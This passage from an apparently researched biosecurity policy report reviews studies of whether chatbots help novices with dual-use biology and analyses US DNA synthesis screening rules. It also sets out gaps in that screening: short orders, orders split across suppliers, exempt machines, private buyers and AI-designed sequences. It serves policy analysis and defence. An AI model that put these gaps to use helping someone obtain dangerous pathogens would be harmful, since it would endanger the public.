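*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with chatbots beat the experts on three. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't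 getting the most out of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that could use leading chatbots, with some safety filters switched off, or a group that had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group a participant was in.

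| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the most commonly achieved core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot group did get further through the work, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

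Many people read results like these as proof that laboratory skill is the real barrier. Such skill is partly tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Aum Shinrikyo's failures (see Section 2) fit this view, as does the fact that over 90 per cent of the participants failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to hide.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagree. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they and colleagues at RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Some participants may therefore have failed because they followed bad instructions, not because they were clumsy. The 2026 models they tested gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently. *The Myth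 of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that some forms of misuse need only basic skills, which people can learn.

The trial gives this view some support, since nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without a chatbot. A patient group could recruit several people and give them longer. It would still have to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, which the trial did not test. The need for laboratory skill seems to be an obstacle for most groups, but relying on it for long would be unwise.

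Neither study measured how much AI helps experts. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes how researchers have already used AI to produce new viruses, but these were trained scientists. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A terrorist group would benefit from a design model mainly if it had recruited a trained scientist, and someone that skilled might not need to design anything new.

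### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. Before shipping, a company can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. These checks apply equally to lone individuals and wealthy organisations. They also apply whether the attacker used a chatbot, a design model or a textbook, and however cheap it has become to train a model.

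Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when researchers showed that they could make a virus from chemically synthesised DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties behind it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

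- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
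- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its biggest gap, the one in NTI's title, is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A terrorist group is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so it would be screened only if its supplier chose to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

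*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes biologists who point to other weaknesses in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that it doesn't cover orders shorter than 50 nucleotides and that a customer could split purchases among suppliers, much as a renter could split a training run among compute providers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy exempts benchtop machines already in use and applies only in the United States, and that some ways of obtaining a dangerous pathogen don't require synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must write the standards and test the screening systems, but it has no guaranteed funding for the work.

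AI could also weaken the screening. A design model can propose a protein that works like a dangerous one but has a different sequence, which software looking for known sequences may miss. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their makers had updated to detect altered sequences. Two reliably recognised them in pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging but cover only the alterations tested, and Horvitz calls for new methods that rely less on sequences.

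Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. Bills in both chambers would do this, and major American DNA companies have endorsed rules for the whole market. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows the House bill still in committee. If the bills aren't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

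Foreign suppliers are harder to reach, although Hopkins (2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*) thinks many would adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it succeeds, up to a fifth of suppliers might not do both, so the foundation also wants to keep attackers from finding out which ones.
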